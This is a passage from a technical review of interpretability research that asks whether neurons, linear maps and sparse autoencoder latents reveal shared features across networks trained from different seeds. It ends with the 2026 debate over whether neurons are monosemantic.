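The ranking is correct when the networks have equal widths, but it reverses when the pair with identical features includes a much narrower network. Two seeds of one design have the same width, but the problem still arises when researchers compare how consistent two designs of different widths are across seeds. The seeds of the narrower design could score lower only because each has to compress its features more.

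Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker compression could explain why larger models appear more alike. The evidence is mixed. If they are right, the trend should survive the correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues proposed, but the trend in CKA weakened considerably. Models did still share near neighbours after the correction, and Liu and colleagues argue that linear compression would preserve these neighbourhoods while distorting the global arrangement. But Gröger and colleagues also found that the distances between near neighbours didn't match across models. Random compression distorts short and long distances by about the same percentage, so it isn't clear that it would produce this pattern. Liu and colleagues leave a formal analysis to future work.

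### Recovering the features before comparing

If the low scores come from packing, they should rise once the features are separated. Liu and colleagues first tested this with 1,024 artificial features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. They trained sparse autoencoders to output the true feature values. Agreement between the recovered features stayed near 1 until there were too few neurons to recover them, while agreement between the neurons fell steadily as compression increased. Two encoders that both output the true values must agree, so this confirms only that the neurons still carried the information.

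The more realistic test used SAEs trained separately on each network's activations alone. A linear map between the SAEs' latents did much better than one between the neurons, and came close to the result with known features. But the SAEs used the true dictionary size and number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real network.

They then tested two pretrained vision models, DINO, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They trained SAEs on 40,000 ImageNet images and tested them on another 10,000. For most pairs of layers, the first layer's latents predicted the second layer's neurons better than the first layer's neurons did. As a positive control, they replaced the target activations with an SAE's reconstructions, which are by definition weighted sums of sparse latents. The latents usually predicted these better than the neurons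 did too, as the theory requires.

This improvement can't come from undoing a rotation, as the soft-matching improvements that Longon and colleagues found could, because the linear map between neurons could already undo one. But the SAEs had an unfair advantage, because Liu and colleagues trained them jointly. Each encoder had to produce latents from which the decoders could rebuild both layers, so training optimised the latents for much the same prediction as the later test. The latents were also nonlinear and twice as numerous as the neurons, which could have helped even without superposition, as in the regressions of Longon and colleagues. The positive control doesn't address these problems, which would require a negative control with a target layer known to have no superposition.

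The experiment also provides little evidence about seeds. It covered 630 pairs of layers, the number of possible pairs among 36 sets of activations. If both models have 12 layers, as the list of recorded positions suggests, more than half of these pairs came from within a single model.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, avoided joint training by fitting a separate SAE to each of 30 representations from language, image and combined models. They then measured how far the representations agreed on each input's nearest neighbours among 1,000 inputs. With ten neighbours, agreement was mostly higher for the latents than for the original activations, especially between image and text models. With 100 neighbours, it was consistently lower. They did not interpret CKA between latents, because latents are sparse and never negative, which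 biases the score. Separate SAEs can therefore reveal some shared structure, but whether two models look more alike in their latents than in their activations depends on the measure.

### Whether seeds really choose unrelated packings

The estimate of $m/n$ assumes that the features are uncorrelated and that the compressions are unrelated. Liu and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second assumption. In animals, the tuning of some visual neurons is strikingly similar between individuals and even between species, from cells in the early visual cortex to cells that respond to faces. Some prominent features may reliably have dedicated neurons. The edge detectors that recurred in the first layer of the AlexNets also suggest this.

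The two assumptions are also connected, because correlations between features can lead different seeds to the same packing. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result about linear autoencoders, which compress and rebuild their input without a nonlinearity. If $W$ is the compression matrix, the best $W^{\top}W$ is the projection onto the $m$ directions in which the features vary most. Those directions depend only on the data, so every well-trained seed should have the same $W^{\top}W$. This is the matrix $G$ in the formula for CKA, so any two seeds should have a CKA of 1. They can still have different neurons, because rotating the compressed activations leaves $W^{\top}W$ unchanged. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, they vary equally in every direction, so different seeds can learn different directions.

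Prieto and colleagues found that autoencoders with a ReLU at the output behaved similarly when the compression was tight or when training penalised large weights. They trained these networks to rebuild lists of which common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words with related meanings clustered together, and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle that was already present in the correlations between the month names. Interference can help in this arrangement, because an active "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually correct.

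Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, provide indirect evidence about how much packings vary. They trained small classifiers with fewer neurons than classes, varied the correlations in the input data, and searched for slight changes to an input that would make a network misclassify it. Such attacks exploit interference, so an attack designed for one network should work on another if the same features interfere in both. The success rate on other networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' packings became more alike. So networks trained on the same kind of data can have almost unrelated or nearly identical packings, depending on the data.

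Real images and text are full of correlations, so $m/n$ is probably too low for real networks. But we can't tell how much too low from geometry alone because, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out, bounds on how many directions fit into a space don't predict which arrangement training will produce.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Poorly matched neurons can have at least three causes. The networks may have packed the same features in unrelated ways. They may share a space but have different axes inside it. Or they may have learned different features. Neuron matching alone can't tell these causes apart, but linear maps and SAE latents can help.

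| Explanation | Neuron matching | Linear map between neurons | Matching of SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, unrelated packings | poor | poor | good |
| Common space, different axes | poor | good | good |
| Different features | poor | poor | poor |

The predictions for latents assume that the SAEs recover the features. If they don't, even identical features will seem mismatched, so poor agreement between latents is weak evidence that the networks learned different features.

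Networks that differ only by a rotation can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Lawrence Chan distinguishes the two in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, and suggests that one of the most likely causes of polysemantic neurons besides superposition is that training stops at a solution that works well but happens to mix features. Training puts little pressure on the network to separate those features if they are rarely active together. Another possible cause is that the network uses one neuron for several correlated features. Chan still expects superposition to account for a substantial share of polysemantic neurons, and does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model.

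Chan also warns that methods advertised as solutions to superposition may work only in the easier case where a rotation is enough to separate the features. Similarly, a good linear map between networks trained from different seeds is evidence against unrelated packings, but it doesn't rule out superposition within each network. For example, two of Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, trained from different seeds, could store the same 10,000 words in the same 1,000-dimensional subspace and differ only in their axes. A linear map between them would be perfect, even though neither network would have a neuron for each word.

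Between real CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from different seeds, Dong and colleagues' linear maps explained 63% to 88% of the variance. If unrelated packings of equally strong features caused the whole shortfall, $m/n$ would have to lie in the same range, so the features could outnumber the neurons by at most about 60%. People who invoke superposition often have in mind thousands of features per layer, which is far more than that, so either the packings are related or the features aren't equally strong.

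### When a few strong features dominate

Unequal strength makes the three explanations hard to separate, because one pair of layers can fit all of them at once. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derived nearly the same formula for CKA while studying brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons in a region. In their version, the number of features $n$ gives way to an effective number of dimensions,

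$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. With 1,000 equal directions, $\gamma$ is 1,000. If a few directions carry nearly all the variance, it is close to the number of those few.

Suppose each network again has 100 neurons and 1,000 features, but ten strong features carry 90% of the variance and the other 990 share the remaining 10%. Then $\gamma$ is about 12, and two unrelated random packings have a CKA of about 0.89. The best linear map explains about 90% of the variance, while a neuron's correlation with its best single counterpart is only about 0.65. For the ten strong features, the networks share a space and differ in their axes, as these scores indicate. But the networks have packed the 990 weak features in unrelated ways, and the linear map explains only about 9% of the activity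 that comes from them.

Now suppose that the two networks share the ten strong features but have entirely different weak ones. CKA is still about 0.89, and the linear map explains about 89% of the variance instead of 90%. Neither score reveals whether the networks have 1,000 features in common or ten. (All the values for this example are calculations.)

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, explain why only the strong features survive compression. A direction remains recognisable after random compression if its variance is above a threshold that depends on the ratio of inputs to neurons. A direction below the threshold mixes with other weak directions and becomes almost unidentifiable. They confirmed the predicted pattern for the leading directions of a ResNet-18 layer by randomly compressing its activations into fewer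 neurons.

Weak features can matter as much as strong ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two independent properties, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. It classified new examples perfectly by both, but in its second-to-last layer the linear property accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for only about 5%.

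Even without superposition, two networks that compute the same property can score as less similar than two that compute different ones. The original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), used RSA to compare networks trained on different tasks. Two networks that had both learned whether a sum was odd or even were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only simple linear functions. Lampinen and colleagues attribute part of this to the order of learning, since networks tend to learn easy properties first and represent them more strongly. The other part is that networks can compute a hard property in several ways, and the intermediate steps may discard different information. In that case, no map can fully convert one network's activations into the other's. Two networks can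 therefore have different features in a hidden layer and still compute the same function.

A better test would remove the strong shared directions and fit a new linear map to what remains. In the example with 990 weak features, this map would explain nearly all of the remaining variance if the networks shared a space, about 9% if they had packed the same features at random, and none if the features were different. Canonical correlations are a partial substitute for this test because they count every direction equally. They were mostly low for the ResNets that Feng and colleagues trained on merged classes, even though CKA was high. Those networks therefore don't fully share a space, but their weak directions could contain either the same features packed differently or different features.

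## Neurons and learned features across seeds in language models

If two networks encode the same features in different neurons, comparing the features directly should reveal a match that comparing neurons and subspaces misses. For language models, researchers usually estimate the features with sparse autoencoders and compare the latents. This helps only if latents recur across seeds more reliably than neurons do.

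### How many GPT-2 neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for recurring neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They recorded the outputs of the MLPs' hidden neurons, whose directions the nonlinearity privileges, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. As a baseline, they repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons, roughly a rotation, and subtracted the resulting average. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

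Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in the medium-sized GPT-2 were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled, and theirs is fairly strict because it applies after the subtraction. A neuron with an excess correlation of 0.3 isn't universal by this definition, but it matches much better than a rotated axis would.

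The result doesn't depend much on which seeds are compared. For a typical neuron, the highest and lowest of the four correlations differed by only 0.05. So a neuron that lacks a counterpart in one model usually lacks one in the others too, which the single pair of AlexNets couldn't show.

Universal neurons include some that respond to a particular letter, one that responds when the previous token contains a comma, and one that responds to medical text. These neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects a single rare feature. For the other neurons, the input to the nonlinearity usually follows a bell curve. This shape is consistent with superposition, because a sum of many features would produce it, but almost any sum of many unrelated numbers would too. Whether these other neurons are interpretable is a separate question that researchers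 still disputed in 2026.

Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. This is compatible with de Varda and colleagues' suggestion that recurring MLP neurons account for the partial agreement between residual streams. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that removing them significantly raised the loss.

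### Latents and neurons side by side

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, compared neurons and latents directly. They trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, then trained a separate SAE with 4,096 latents on the 512 MLP neurons of each. For every neuron and every latent, they found the most correlated counterpart in the other model.

| Unit | Median correlation with best counterpart | Squared |
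|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Latent | 0.72 | 0.52 |

A typical latent therefore accounts for about half of its counterpart's variance, and a typical neuron for about a fifth. One would expect this if the two transformers had learned similar features but arranged them differently across their neurons.

The comparison somewhat favours latents, because each latent has eight times as many possible matches as each neuron. Bricken and colleagues also trained dictionaries with only 512 latents. Comparing two of these dictionaries would remove the advantage and help test whether the improvement requires superposition.

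Two latents that respond to the same text might still affect the model's output differently. Bricken and colleagues checked this by correlating the latents' output weights, which determine how much each latent raises or lowers the probability of every possible next token. A latent for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart, but their output weights correlated at only 0.23. Two latents for the abbreviated name of the journal *PLOS ONE* had an activation correlation of 0.98 and a negative correlation between their output weights. Both strongly raise the probability of the full stop that follows the name in citations. Their weights on other tokens look like interference, which does little harm because the model already gives those tokens a low probability. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the tokens that actually came next, latents with similar activations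 usually had similar effects.

They took recurrence as evidence that latents are real, or at least reproducible, units. They also noted that dictionary learning itself could produce agreement by introducing the same artefacts each time. Low correlations are ambiguous too, because the transformers may have learned different features or the SAEs may have divided up the same features differently.

### The arrangement of latents

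Two dictionaries could have a similar overall geometry even if their individual latents failed to match. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested for such similarity in pairs of related models, mostly of different sizes. They paired latents by activation correlation and made a table for each model. Each row held one latent's decoder direction, which is the pattern of activations the latent adds when the SAE rebuilds a layer. They then applied SVCCA and RSA, which are usually used to compare how two networks arrange inputs, to the tables to compare how the two dictionaries arrange latents.

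SVCCA between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. A linear map can therefore align many of the paired directions, but the distances between latents in one model correspond only weakly to those in the other. Groups of latents with related meanings also aligned. For 24 latents about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings of the same latents. The result for a group of latents about countries in two Gemma models was not statistically significant.

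These scores describe only the latents that matched best. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no strongly activating token in common, and latents that shared a partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained. For two versions of Llama 3, only 7% remained, and even these had an SVCCA of 0.3. The results show that latents with good counterparts are arranged similarly in both models, but not that the spaces agree where single latents fail to match.

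### Two dictionaries for one network

SAEs also start from random weights, so their latents may depend on the seed even when the network stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched the latents one-to-one by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

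The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. After seven more were trained, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents per SAE, two SAEs trained from different seeds shared 30%.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar decline with dictionary size, using a different matching rule.

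| Source | Latents per SAE | Shared across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The lowest figures come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), where only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched. It counted latents as matched only if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their similarity was at least 0.7. Differences in training are more likely to be the main reason for the low figures than this strict rule. Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one matching and simple nearest-neighbour matching gave mostly the same pairs, while longer training increased the overlap between seeds and allowing more latents to be active at once reduced it.

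Some unshared latents are still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English. On average, though, shared latents were easier to describe, and the latents that were active most often tended to recur in every SAE.

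The type of SAE also matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent has a similar one in another run, again with a similarity threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if in at most 5%. They compared several types of SAE with 16,384 latents each.

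| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of that number, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable but explained less variance. Worse reconstruction can't be the whole reason for their stability, because when the L1 and TopK SAEs both explained about 86% of the variance, 76% of latents were stable with the L1 penalty and 62% with TopK.

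Even with longer training, about 8% of latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Like Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues gave every SAE its data in the same order and varied only the starting weights. Even fewer latents might recur if the data order varied too.

### Why this limits comparisons between networks

When researchers train one SAE on each of two networks, a latent can fail to match because the networks differ or because the SAEs do. Suppose that two SAEs trained on a single network share only 42% of their latents. If 30% match between two different networks, the other 70% don't necessarily represent different features, because 58% would fail to match even if the networks were identical.

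A useful comparison therefore needs at least two SAEs per network, so that we can judge agreement between networks against agreement within each one. Both kinds of agreement have to be measured the same way. Paulo and Belrose could compare weights because both SAEs took the same neurons as input, but the neurons of two independently trained networks have no common order, and their residual streams have no common axes. Comparisons between networks usually rely on activations instead, so we can't compare the 42% directly with Bricken and colleagues' correlation of 0.72. That correlation reflects differences between the transformers and between the SAEs, in unknown proportions.

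High agreement between latents is more informative than low agreement, because two unstable dictionaries are unlikely to contain the same rare and specific latent by chance. The agreement can still come from something other than learning, such as the tokens both networks receive.

### Latents that split and combine

Even with perfectly stable training, the latents would depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Latents from a larger SAE were added to a smaller one, and the change in reconstruction error was measured. Some improved the reconstruction, so they contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated existing latents, so they had to be swapped in for those latents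 instead.

Smaller SAEs miss some features that larger ones learn. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

Larger dictionaries also divide up the same information differently. Bricken and colleagues had found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Leask and colleagues found that latents can also combine. In their example, inputs have three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. SAE training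 rewards having few active latents, so it favours the nine combinations even though colour and shape vary independently.

Matching works poorly in such cases. If the directions for "blue" and "square" have equal length and are at right angles, the direction for "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 with each, which just passes the usual threshold. Adding a third property to the combination lowers the similarity to 0.58, and the match fails. When all nine combinations are equally common, the on-off activity of "blue square" correlates with that of "blue" at only 0.5. Two networks with identical representations of colour and shape could therefore appear to have different features if their SAEs learned different combinations.

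Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE, to test whether the first SAE's latents were combinations of simpler ones. The second SAE approximated each of the 49,152 latents by combining about four of its own 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into components for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the components explained just 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which means many latents contain something besides a sum of simpler ones.

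Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and recommended choosing the size to suit the task. It would make sense to compare networks at several dictionary sizes and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether other SAEs miss what an unstable latent represents or represent it with different directions. The unstable latents lay in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space. Their decoder directions spread over roughly 60% to 65% of the space's total number of dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of this part in one SAE accounted for another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as for the first SAE's.

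Some of this overlap is inevitable, since a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of the squared length of a typical direction. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions gives more specific evidence. It did almost as well on SAEs from other seeds, so unstable latents must be concentrated in similar regions each time.

They also built an artificial example in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds nearly always recovered the 80. The other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. So two SAEs, like two networks, can share a subspace but represent it with different axes.

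Shi, Han and colleagues expect the SAE's starting weights and the penalty on large weights to determine which directions it learns within such a subspace, but to have less effect on the subspace itself. To test this directly, they propose training SAEs with and without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of stable or unstable latents and measured how well the SAE rebuilt the activations and how well GPT-2 then predicted the next token. Removing unstable latents did much less damage, even when they removed four times as many to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity. The unstable latents more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Comparing only the stable latents may be reasonable for a broad account of what two networks share, but it might exclude a rare feature that a researcher is looking for.

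### Making dictionaries more consistent

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers should measure consistency routinely, and that low consistency isn't inevitable. With suitable choices, TopK SAEs on language models reached 0.80 on their measure, the average similarity between matched latents. In tests with known features, this measure was a good indicator of whether the SAE had recovered them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating an SAE's latents as one valid decomposition among several.

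An average similarity of 0.80 is consistent with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because an average can be high even when many latents match poorly. If 60% of latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but 40% would fall below the threshold of 0.7.

Other researchers have changed how SAEs are trained. The method in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), developed for vision models, ties each direction in the dictionary to archetypes taken from the data, so the dictionary depends less on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary can therefore be made more stable with little loss of accuracy, though this method requires training several SAEs first.

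SAE latents can become more consistent without getting closer to the features a network uses. Two SAEs can agree simply because they started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They warn that this may explain some of the agreement that other researchers found between SAEs on neighbouring layers. A constraint on the dictionary could have a similar but milder effect. If the constraint rather than the network determines the SAE's directions, SAEs trained on two different networks may agree only because they share the constraint.

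### One dictionary for several networks

Using the same SAE on both networks avoids differences between SAEs. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried this on nine seeds of Pythia-70M. An SAE trained on one seed's residual stream reconstructed the other seeds' activations badly, and from the third layer on it did worse than predicting the average activation. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two residual streams, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of latents had activations that correlated above 0.5 across seeds, compared with at most 8% before the rotation.

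The fitted rotations looked random. They were no closer than a random rotation to leaving the axes unchanged or to just reordering the neurons. This agrees with de Varda and colleagues, who found that single neurons of the residual stream match poorly, although the small advantage they found for the original axes would be hard to detect in McCann's tests.

The high reconstruction scores are weak evidence of shared features. In a smaller transformer that McCann also studied, the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariances as the real activations. The correlations between latents are a better test, but another of McCann's results casts doubt on the latents themselves. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed, the decoder directions matched without any rotation, with an average similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. The best matches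 between two unrelated sets of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would average about 0.16. If the residual streams really differ by a random rotation, the directions that reconstruct them should differ too.

One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoders changed little during training. Shi, Li and colleagues found that an SAE can score well even when its decoder changes little. In that case, McCann's correlations would show that a rotation aligns the residual streams but provide little evidence about learned features.

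Researchers can also train one dictionary on several networks at once. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one set of latents. On average, the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Across models, the activations of its latents correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of latents matched between separately trained SAEs.

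Training directly rewards much of this agreement. For each piece of text, all four models use the same active latents, and the latents computed from one model must also reconstruct the activations of the others. Ognev and colleagues therefore selected latents separately for each model when testing. This greatly affected the results for SPARC, an earlier method, which had higher correlations than SharedSAE when latents were selected jointly but lower ones when they were selected separately.

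Testing the models separately removes the forced agreement at test time, but the encoders have still learned to produce matching latents. When Ognev and colleagues freeze the dictionary and add a new model, they also train its encoder to match the latents selected by the original models. Similarities that training didn't directly reward are more convincing evidence. Descriptions of latents often carried over from one model to another, and scores for how latents relate to a model's inputs and outputs correlated at about 0.5 across models, so the shared latents have related but clearly not identical roles.

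Crosscoders, which also learn one dictionary for several sets of activations, have a similar bias. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that the training objective favours latents that help reconstruct both models' activations, because it adds up the errors for both. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that a standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared between two independently trained models even though each latent's decoder directions in the two models had almost no similarity. The paper concludes that the method overestimates sharing. That may well be true, but low similarity isn't good evidence for it, because independently trained models have different axes, so even the same feature would usually point in a different direction in each. Crosscoders can also underestimate sharing. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders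 to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows how an L1 penalty can make a latent seem to belong to only one model when it is present in both.

One could measure the bias by training a joint dictionary on two networks while shuffling the inputs of one. Any latents that still appeared shared would be artifacts of the method.

### Untrained networks as a control

Agreement between latents can also come from the text itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, a language model could describe the latents of the random copies about as well as those of the trained models. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations about equally well.

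This is possible because a random transformer still gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE can find latents for particular words. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In random models, most latents responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range. When they gave each token a new random embedding each time it appeared, the descriptions were hardly better than chance.

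Two untrained networks could therefore both have a latent for the word "the", with almost perfectly correlated activations. Bricken and colleagues noted that many of their own latents respond to single tokens, so some of the 0.72 correlation may come from the text that both transformers processed. Latents that depend on context, or that respond to many different words with a common meaning, are better evidence that two networks learned the same features.

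Stability across SAEs distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, even though many still had convincing descriptions. Because this control used only one random network, it doesn't provide a baseline for correlations between two trained networks. That baseline would require training a separate SAE on each of two random networks and measuring the correlation between them.

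## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons have one job

Superposition can explain poor matching only if networks put unrelated features into the same neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) still assumed that each neuron contributes to several features of a computation and that its role depends on the context. By the end of November, researchers at Goodfire had published evidence that most neurons in large language models have one job or only a few, and researchers at Anthropic had found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these findings are right, most mismatches between seeds need another explanation.

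### Two famous examples reread

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that interpretability researchers had misread their best-known examples of polysemanticity and superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped make these examples famous. Both come from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. In one, the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the other, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could supposedly recover it.

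The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team reinterpreted the cat neuron. Researchers had studied it by synthesising the images that activate it most strongly, but these pick up stray whiskers and fur because the training set contains so many animals. Cammarata's team kept the synthesis closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it most. They concluded that it detects V shapes, including fox faces, flames and the water jets of a fireboat, and that round shapes suppress it. The supposed dog neurons seem to detect objects that face the camera and have symmetrical sides, as both dogs and cars often do. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

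The V-shape account covers flames and water jets as well as cat faces and car fronts. This makes it more convincing than an account of the faces and cars alone, because anyone looking for something those two have in common can easily find it. A stricter test would be to use the V-shape account to predict the neuron's response to images that nobody had looked at when forming the account.

Cammarata also retrained the network with architectural improvements made since 2014, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained version. The improved design's neurons stayed interpretable across a 300-fold range of network sizes. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. In another experiment that 高 reports, Cammarata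 cut one layer of the original network from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable but broader, and one of them merged about ten curve detectors for different angles. Under superposition, the ten neurons should have responded to jumbles of unrelated features.

The layer with ten neurons is an easy test, though. Superposition is most useful when features are rarely active together, and almost every photograph contains curves at many angles, so the theory predicts little superposition in that layer. The range of sizes is better evidence because it includes deep layers, where features are rarer.

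### One job for each sign

The claim about language models concerns the hidden neurons of their MLPs. In most current models, such a neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth variant of the ReLU. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a fixed output vector. The first factor acts as a gate that is nearly closed when $g\cdot h$ is strongly negative. When the gate is open, $a$ takes the sign of $u\cdot h$, so the neuron can fire positively on some texts and negatively on others. Cammarata calls the two signs "poles" and judges them separately.

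In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Earlier figures were far lower. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Cammarata's standard for one job is fairly generous. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, which Cammarata counts as related offshoots. Some apparent second jobs came from a labelling tool that used only the preceding text, so its labels missed that the *Titanic* neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Other neurons develop in steps during training, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do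 it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata presents the percentages as a rough guide and warns that they depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing.

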